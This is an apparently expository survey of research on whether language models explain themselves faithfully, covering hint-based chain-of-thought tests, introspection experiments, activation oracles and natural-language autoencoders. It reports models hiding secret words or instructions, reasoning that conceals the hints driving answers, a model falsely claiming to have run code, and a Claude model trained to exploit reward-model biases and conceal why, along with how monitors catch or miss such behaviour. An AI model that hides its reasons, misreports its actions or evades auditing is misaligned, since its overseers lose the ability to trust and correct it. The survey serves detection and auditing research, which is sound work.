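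Some questions don't need the whole procedure. For example, a single run answers a what-if question and leaves little to verify. FAX is more useful when someone asks why a model did something or what it plans to do, because those answers involve more interpretation.

Using FAX in a new field also requires experts to decide which edits make sense. A medical version would need rules against edits that give a patient an impossible combination of test results. Kim and colleagues ran it only with Qwen3 models, so it is unclear how much a stronger language model would gain from verification, or how often it would need to correct its drafts.

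They also tested FAX only with language-model evaluators. A before-and-after experiment with people, like the one in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, could show whether FAX improves human understanding. Over-reliance is also worth measuring, because Kim and colleagues warn that people may reduce their oversight when an explanation seems authoritative. In the loan study, people often gave up correct answers after seeing explanations, and the label "verified" could make them more willing to do so.

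## Asking a language model to explain its own answers

FAX checks a language model's claims about a separate target model. When people ask a language model about its own answers, the same network is both the explainer and the target. A simple addition problem suggests that this does not make the model well placed to explain its answers correctly.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku what 36 + 59 is, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got that answer, it described the method schools teach, replying that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

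When the researchers traced the computation, they found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits and worked like a memorised addition table, in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither route carries a 1, and both were also active in the conversation in which Claude described carrying, so Claude had not switched methods.

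Claude's account was partly right, since one route does combine the 6 and the 9, but the rest describes how people add. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training strengthened whatever internal steps produced correct sums, while the model learned what an explanation of a sum looks like from explanations that people had written. Nothing in this process required the model's explanations to match its internal steps.

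### What tracing can establish

The tracing method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using components that are easier to interpret, called features. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Each feature responds to a particular kind of input, such as a number ending in 9, and researchers label it by looking at texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of which features influenced which, remove the minor features and group related ones by hand.

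The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change the features' activity in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, the feature for 6 + 9 was also active when Claude completed a journal citation. The missing year was 1995, the sum of the volume number (36) and the year before the journal's founding (1959). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's answer changed to 1998.

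The method has large gaps. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and nobody can interpret the remaining error. It also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. These patterns determine what information the model takes from earlier words. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The trace is therefore good evidence that the two parallel routes exist, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributed to the sum. One addition problem also can't show how often a model's explanations are wrong.

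The same study looked at *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Unlike the account of carrying that Claude gave after answering, this reasoning can affect the answer, because the model uses its earlier words as input when it continues. In one example, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it did compute the root of 64.

In another example, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't compute such a cosine directly, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the 4. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning about the cosine changed to match each suggestion, while its reasoning about the square root always arrived at the correct value. Anyone who can send a model questions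 can run a similar test, because varying the suggested answer doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### Planting a hint

In a planted-hint test, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a cue that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the change. The experimenter then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it:

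acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that the hint changed

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version, in which the prompt contained example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option in new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the answer and didn't mention the pattern.

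Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it. In a further experiment, training rewarded a model for answers it could get by exploiting hints. The model learned to use them, but its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

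Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Users often make suggestions, but hints presented as a user's suggestion had one of the lowest acknowledgement rates, 53.9%.

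These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 changed answers, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the user-suggestion hints, the classifiers in some cases agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though a gap as large as the one between 40% and 90% is probably real.

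Many users see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that the final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning. The search also can't distinguish between mentioning a hint and admitting to following it. In either case, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

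*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the hint in the model's own reasoning. For example, the experimenters might insert the thought that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, then check whether the model gives this as its reason for leaving him out. As the title indicates, the models tend not to mention the inserted reason.

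Hint tests may understate how faithful written reasoning is on harder problems. A model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning, so what it writes need not affect the result. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but also evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

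Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The reasoning for at least one of these answers must be wrong, and something other than a sound comparison must have produced that answer.

### Explanations that help with prediction

Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests detect only particular failures, which may disappear as models improve. A model could learn to mention every planted hint while its explanations still reveal nothing useful about how it decides. They therefore measured how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions. Self-explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The overall conclusion was the same when the observers read the model's chain of thought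 instead of an explanation written for the user.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth found what look like much larger gains. They took yes-or-no questions that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 had answered and altered each in seven ways, such as replacing a word with a related one or changing "all" to "some". A judge saw the original question and answer, with or without the model's explanation, and predicted the model's answer to the altered question.

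| Who made the predictions | Average gain from a chain of thought | Average gain from a later justification |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 30 points | 32 points |
| Stronger language model (GPT-4.1) | 15 points | 16 points |

These gains are for language-model judges, which could decline to guess. Hong and Roth counted declining as a wrong prediction, and much of the weaker judge's improvement came from declining less often. In one typical condition, with GPT-4's chains of thought, the judge made a prediction for 57% of questions without the explanation and 91% with it, and its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. But when it did make a prediction, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%.

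If the judge had flipped a coin instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%. The gain would have been 16 points instead of 33, which is still substantial.

The 28 people in the study always had to guess, and they gained much less. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. With 100 questions of each of the seven types, a difference this small could easily be chance. Yet their average confidence that they could predict the model rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. This large rise in confidence with little improvement resembles the loan study's result.

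The participants' comments suggest when explanations help. One participant read in a model's explanation that programs provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and used this to infer how the model would answer a question about whether students were guaranteed lunch. But in another case, a participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

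An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without describing how the model computes them, as with the two pocket calculators that return the same products by different methods. Someone who believed that Claude adds by carrying the one would still predict its answers to other sums correctly. Such an explanation may be enough for a user who only wants to know what the model will do next.

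But a model can also unexpectedly break a rule that it gives in its explanation. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone relying on the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again, since the numbers were still equal. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five of the language models making predictions got the answer wrong.

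Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant information. When the task was to predict people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the altered case changed the person's education or occupation, while changing their sex, race or age made no clear difference. The overall pattern therefore doesn't suggest that models hide their biases, though individual cases like the one above might.

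### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider could?

Self-explanations would be less valuable if another model could write equally good ones from the outside. It therefore matters whether a model has *privileged access* to itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares such access to hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. The hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is roughly that a suitably prompted language model can report on internal computations that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone.

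An accurate self-report doesn't show that a model can observe its own internal state. One study found that a language model could often tell whether its sampling temperature had been high or low, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. But when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting. A different model given the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well, so both models were relying only on evidence in the text.

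A fair test therefore needs an outsider with the same information. Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. This result agrees with Mayne and colleagues' finding that self-explanations beat those from stronger outside models.

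Other comparisons found no such advantage. When Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched another model's. Similarity could also explain Binder's result, since models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and each model is most similar to itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey accepts that models are best at modeling themselves and attributes this to each model sharing learned concepts with itself. He does not think this shows that models observe their own processing.

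*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the most detailed case for doubting that models can introspect, by re-examining three experiments. In the first, researchers measured a pattern in a model's activations as it processed short sentences about people's actions, and sorted the sentences into two groups by that measurement. They then gave the model examples from each group and had it predict the group for new sentences. It did better than chance, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations.

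Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words' initial representations, before any of the model's layers had processed them. This classifier did at least as well as the model. The researchers then created groups of sentences that still depended on the activations but no longer tracked the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always naming the larger group. If the model had been reading its activations, it should have been able to learn these groups too.

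The second experiment gave models false claims, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The models then predicted how strongly each claim had competed with what they had learned in training. Across four comparisons, their predictions were right 42% to 54% of the time. A classifier given only two words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% to 57% of the time.

In Lindsey's experiment, researchers added the activation pattern for a concept directly to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude models sometimes did, although they could not have learned of the change from the prompt. Singh and colleagues accept that this requires access to internal states, but doubt that the models recognised the change as tampering. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and used only the prompt to steer the model towards a concept. Four models with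 public weights often reported tampering in these trials too, even when told how to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

Singh and colleagues' results show that two of the experiments didn't demonstrate privileged access, and that the third may have demonstrated only a general sense that something was unusual. The results don't show that models lack privileged access. The researchers also set a higher standard than a user may need, because they want evidence that a model represents its own states as such. A person who asks why a model refused a request needs an accurate answer, whether or not a dedicated monitoring process produced it.

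### Training a model to explain itself

If ordinary training doesn't produce accurate self-explanation, developers can train for it directly. But this training also changes the model, so by the time a model has learned to describe how it used to behave, it may behave differently.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem with Qwen3-8B, a small language model with public weights. They recorded its answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Suppose it answered A with the hint and B without it. The correct explanation would then be that removing the hint would change the answer to B. They fine-tuned the model to give such explanations while minimising

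explanation error + λ × drift from the original answers

where λ sets how strongly training keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were. Some answers changed anyway. The model might now answer B with or without the hint, in which case the explanation it had learned was out of date. The researchers could then check whether its explanations matched its old behaviour or its current behaviour.

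The model's explanations usually matched its current behaviour, even though nobody had trained it on explanations of that new behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. When the model's current and earlier behaviour differed, its explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time on the hint questions, 82% for judgments of people's conduct in Reddit posts, and 63% for whether it would refuse a request. Before the training, its explanations were exactly right only 14% to 18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt.

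To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a second copy of the original Qwen on the first model's new answers and explanations. This copy explained the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the first model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. The copy began from the same weights, which makes it a good control for the objection that models merely predict similar models well. It doesn't remove the objection, because the copy still differed from the first model.

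The coupling depended on the penalty for drift. Without that penalty, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues suspected that the training explanations had to stay reasonably accurate as the model changed. In a separate experiment, they deliberately made some of them wrong. The coupling held when at least 70% of the explanations were right for the model at that moment, and collapsed at 60% or below.

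But that can't be the full explanation, because the coupling also persisted when all the training explanations came from Llama 3.1, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. Perhaps consistent errors do less harm than random ones. Guo and colleagues also found a counterexample when they varied the learning rate, and they describe their account as incomplete. Even where the coupling persisted, Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

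They also looked for a connection inside the model by copying activations from one prompt into another, one position at a time, and measuring the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the trained model, 0.53 without the penalty, and 0.20 before training. Training appears to have made the answer and the explanation rely on some of the same activations, whereas in the addition example, Claude's explanation seemed to come from a different process than its answer.

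The trained ability is narrow. Each model answered one type of question about one known cue, and it might do so by working out what it would answer without the cue. It would then be good at predicting its own answers but still wouldn't explain how it reaches them. The training also doesn't address what a hint test measures, which is whether a model mentions an influence that the experimenter didn't point out.

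*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training on a wider range of questions. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about it in the third person. They rewarded the observer when its answers matched what the assistant did. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer reported that the assistant had not run anything.

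The researchers then tested the observer on conversations involving flattery, lies, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour. In the table, a score of 1 means a method always ranks a conversation with the bad behaviour above one without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Other models trained on the observer's data | 0.647 and 0.684 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
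| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Stronger outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Observer | 0.907 |

The researchers take the first row as evidence for privileged access, because those two models were larger than Qwen and had the same training data. But both did much worse than an outside model with no such training, so they may have been poor monitors. The gap between 0.907 and 0.828 is probably a better measure of the observer's advantage over an outsider. That advantage disappeared when the observer and the outside model both reasoned before answering, with scores of 0.823 and 0.822.

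After the observer's training, asking the assistant directly worked almost as well as asking the observer, with a score of 0.892. This side effect may be more useful in practice. The two roles evidently influence each other, which is also a risk. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because it could learn to evade them.

### Models that teach people about themselves

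All of these experiments grade single replies. In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim, John Hewitt and colleagues propose that the model use a longer conversation to work out what the user already understands and adapt its explanations to fill the gaps. They compare the model to a teacher whose success depends on what the student learns. Such a model might also teach people concepts it has learned that they don't know.

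They acknowledge that this would sacrifice completeness for interaction. It also relies on a cooperative model, so it is a poor choice for high-stakes situations in which the model might be deceptive. And it would be hard to evaluate, because the user's responses shape the explanation, so researchers could not easily score it separately from the person who received it.

User satisfaction would be a poor substitute, because a model that adapted to each user could widen the gap between confidence and accuracy that Hong and Roth found. If Claude told someone that it adds by carrying the one, and explained the method well, the person might understand addition but be wrong about how Claude does it.

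## Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders: questions about a model's internal states

Researchers can have a second model read a model's activations instead of relying on the model's own account, such as Claude's claim that it carried the one when adding.

In Patchscopes, a method that Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, researchers copy an activation from the target model into a language model partway through a prompt, such as "The name of the city is". The language model then continues the prompt using any information it can extract from the activation. Nobody has trained this model to read activations, so it may interpret them poorly. Later that year, Alexander Pan and colleagues recorded a chatbot's activations while it followed an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and trained a second model to answer questions about the chatbot from those activations.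 They called this task LatentQA.

Models trained this way had answered only narrow sets of questions. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues set out to train models that could answer any question about an activation. They called these models activation oracles.

### How an activation oracle works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model has registered that a film review is positive. The procedure has four steps:

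1. Run the target model on the review and record its activations at one layer, for one or more words.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder for each recorded activation, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt and, just after its second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
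4. Let the oracle finish its computation and write an answer.

The third step uses the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × (v ÷ ‖v‖)

where h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h. With two numbers instead of thousands, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), their lengths are 5 and 20. The formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, which gives (3, 9).

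This rescaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes. Pan and colleagues replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing h after the second layer, the activations reaching that point grew about 100,000-fold during training.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and further training teaches it to use the added vectors. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds:

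- About 600,000 examples asked the oracle to reproduce the text just before or after the recorded activations. Any text can supply such examples, so nobody has to label them.
- About 336,000 were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement was true or a sentence was in the present tense.
- About 64,000 came from LatentQA and asked about a chatbot's instructions.

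The variety of the training data helped, as well as the quantity. Of two oracles trained on 400,000 examples each, one whose examples were 60% text prediction did better on most tests than one trained only on questions. Training took about 10 hours on one graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Recovering what a model conceals

The secret-word test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned each version to hint at one word without writing it. Karvonen and colleagues sent each version a prompt that demanded its secret word but did not contain it, then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma, not on any from a model with a secret.

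It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. That method was based on the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer and reads off the words the model would write next.

In another test, a version of Llama 3.3 followed an instruction without revealing it. The instruction was written in a code that looks like random letters. The oracle recovered it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best interpretability baseline.

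Methods that use only the model's text were competitive with the oracle, and the best of them beat it on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. One such method has the model write the user's next message, starting from words such as "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues also tried the oracle on a film description in which a model got 3 of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements, including two of the errors, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

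The results also depend on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data got 4.4% of the secret words right when it read the whole prompt, but 21.6% when it read a single well-chosen position. Researchers who know the secret can try several positions to see which works best, but an auditor who doesn't know it can't tell which position gives the right answer.

An oracle can also compare two models. Karvonen and colleagues took a model and a version of it fine-tuned to give bad advice, for example about money. They gave both the same harmless request for a joke and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. An auditing agent could often work out the topic of the fine-tuning from the oracle's descriptions of the difference. The agent did about as well as one with a specialised tool that needed tuning for each task, and slightly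 better than one that could only talk to the models.

### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their natural-language autoencoder (NLA) receives one activation, with no question, and describes it in four or five short passages.

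The two models in an NLA both start as copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* turns an activation h into a description z, and the *reconstructor* turns z back into a vector R(z). Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, trying several descriptions of the same activation and becoming more likely to write the kind that led to smaller errors. No one has to say what the activation means, so the method can learn from any text.

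The researchers report how much of the variation in activations the rebuilt vectors capture. A score of 0 means the rebuilt vectors are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means they are perfect. Their NLAs reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with these versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

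An open description may leave out what a user wants to know, but it can also reveal something nobody thought to ask about. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect, and later find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

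Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence, because asking an oracle whether the user is Russian suggests an answer. When they retrained their verbalisers to take questions, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10%. One of these oracles also invented an unrelated reason for a model's answer about electronic locks.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

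The main practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training documents described a fictitious Oxford study of 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic then trained Haiku to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why.

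The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to Haiku and use various tools. To succeed, it had to discover the root cause, that Haiku had learned its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. Auditors with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the auditor got Haiku to suggest chocolate, ran the NLA on the response and found a description that mentioned "known reward model biases".

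Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. When the auditor could search only the early training documents, which included the fictitious study, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

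The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer of this model represented reward-model bias, information an ordinary auditor would lack, and they trained the NLA near that layer. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but never the motive behind them.

### Could the answer come from the text alone?

A model that describes activations might only be recovering text from the target model's input, which the user could read directly. Its descriptions might also include facts from its own training, presented as if they came from the target model.

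Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both possibilities for Patchscopes and for a reader trained on LatentQA. They began with a standard test in which the reader must name, for example, a country's currency from the target model's activations. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same language model the original text and the question, with no activations.

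| Average accuracy on six kinds of fact | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Ministral (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Reader trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave no advantage over the text. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. This text inversion worked about as well as the LatentQA reader for most kinds of fact. Success on this test therefore doesn't show that a reader extracts any information about the target model beyond the text that model was given.

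To keep the information out of the prompt, the researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people, then used prompts containing only a person's name. When the facts fitted the names, the LatentQA reader identified the country of origin 72% of the time, probably because a name often suggests a country. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When they invented both the names and the facts, it got nothing right.

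They also tested the reverse case, in which the reader had learned the invented biographies and the target model had not. The reader still gave answers that matched the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact, although the target had no such facts to report. Each type had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could account for the lowest figures but probably not the highest. The reader seems to have reported some of its own knowledge as if it came from the target model.

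Li and colleagues did not test full activation oracles, and their models were fairly small. In the secret-word test, reconstructing the prompt can't reveal the answer, and the original Gemma contains no information about which word a particular version is hiding. Karvonen and colleagues also recreated the test with shuffled biographies. Their oracles for publicly available models reached about 14%, compared with about 5% for untrained ones, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. This suggests that oracles can recover some of the knowledge that exists only in the target model's weights but miss most of it.

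In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations, taken from a few places in the text, than when it read the text itself. The activations evidently contained clues that Qwen did not use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might have less need for the NLA.

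The objection also applies to the Haiku audit. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned Haiku, so its weights contained traces of the fictitious study. A description that mentioned the study could have drawn on those weights instead of the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know what Haiku has learned, because the copy had learned the same things, but it matters more to one who concludes that Haiku's activation represented the study when it suggested chocolate.

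### When an oracle learns to ignore a secret

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a suspect model's activations can make the oracle worse at finding that model's secret. An auditor might train an oracle this way expecting it to specialize in that model.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained a separate oracle on each version, using the same questions and texts. The table covers versions trained only on the guessing game, which readily gave hints.

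| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A version hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These rates are much higher than the 21% for Gemma. Bersia and Gaintseva used a different model and took activations from its replies, some of which were hints. For versions that had learned to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the gaps between them were smaller.

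The blind spot was specific to the word. The oracle trained on the "leaf" version could still recognise "moon", and vice versa, even when a single target model was hiding both words.

The information reached the oracle but did not appear in its answers. A simple classifier could identify the word from the oracle's own activations near its last layers. When the researchers removed the effect of fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle, the probability it gave to the right word partly recovered. Removing it from earlier layers did not help.

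One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because the word left a trace in all the activations the oracle received during training but had nothing to do with the correct answers.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by training the oracle on the original model and then applying it to the fine-tuned ones. An auditor can do the same if a clean earlier version exists, but there may be none if the model acquired its secret gradually during its main training. The evidence of the problem so far comes from one model and five words, and Bersia and Gaintseva added the activations at a later layer than Karvonen and colleagues did, so other oracles may not have the same weakness.

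### Can an oracle tell when it is wrong?

An oracle that is right a fifth of the time could still be useful if it indicated which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests whether four oracles do this on the secret-word task. Combining 20 words, 100 prompts for the target model and 3 questions for the oracle gave 6,000 cases for each oracle and method.

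The simplest method was to ask the oracle how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time. In one pair of answers, another oracle reported 100% confidence for both the correct answer, "blue", and the wrong one.

Two other methods worked much better. One asks the oracle the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer. In the "blue" example, this gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. The other, forced choice, gives the oracle a list of all 20 candidate words and compares the probabilities it assigns to them.

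The last three columns show how often a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one. A method with no useful information would score 0.5.

| Oracle for | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | Stated confidence | Agreement over 20 answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
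| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

For Qwen3.6-27B, stated confidence was worse than useless, since it tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

Forced choice also made the answers more accurate. When an oracle can write anything, generic words such as "secret" and "password" take probability away from the right word. For every oracle, at least nine in ten of the most confident half of the forced-choice answers were correct.

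But forced choice, unlike agreement, requires a list of possible answers, and an auditor looking for an unknown motive doesn't have one. Five words with known answers are enough to adjust the amount of randomness so that the percentages are reasonably accurate. Even without any known answers, agreement can help an auditor decide which claims to check first.

However, agreement between an oracle's repeated answers probably wouldn't reveal an error it makes consistently. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their oracles often favoured the wrong word with high confidence, so repeated questions could produce the same mistake.

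On more realistic tasks, the answer may be too vague to score. Torrielli and colleagues report that when Arya Jakkli and colleagues tried existing oracles on safety tasks, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

### Invented details in NLA descriptions

NLA descriptions also contain made-up details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this occurs in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for publicly available models. They used a language model to split each description into separate claims and check them against the text that had produced the activation. Depending on the NLA, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. For example, one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three wrong names.

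Given only one of these descriptions, another model could still pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can therefore convey a text's subject and direction while getting most of its details wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes. They found that broad claims were correct more often than specific ones, and that claims were also more likely to be correct if they recurred at several neighbouring words. The reconstructor provides a weaker check, because deleting true claims from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but not consistently enough for readers to judge a single claim this way.

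The rate of false claims in Anthropic's NLAs stayed about the same with longer training. Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models and found that unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved.

They argue that the training objective overlooks some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and left and right cancel out. If each direction has length 1, the reconstructor's lowest possible average squared error is 2, the same as with no description, so the verbaliser gets no reward for an accurate and informative statement.

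Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor, so the verbaliser gets a reward for using it.

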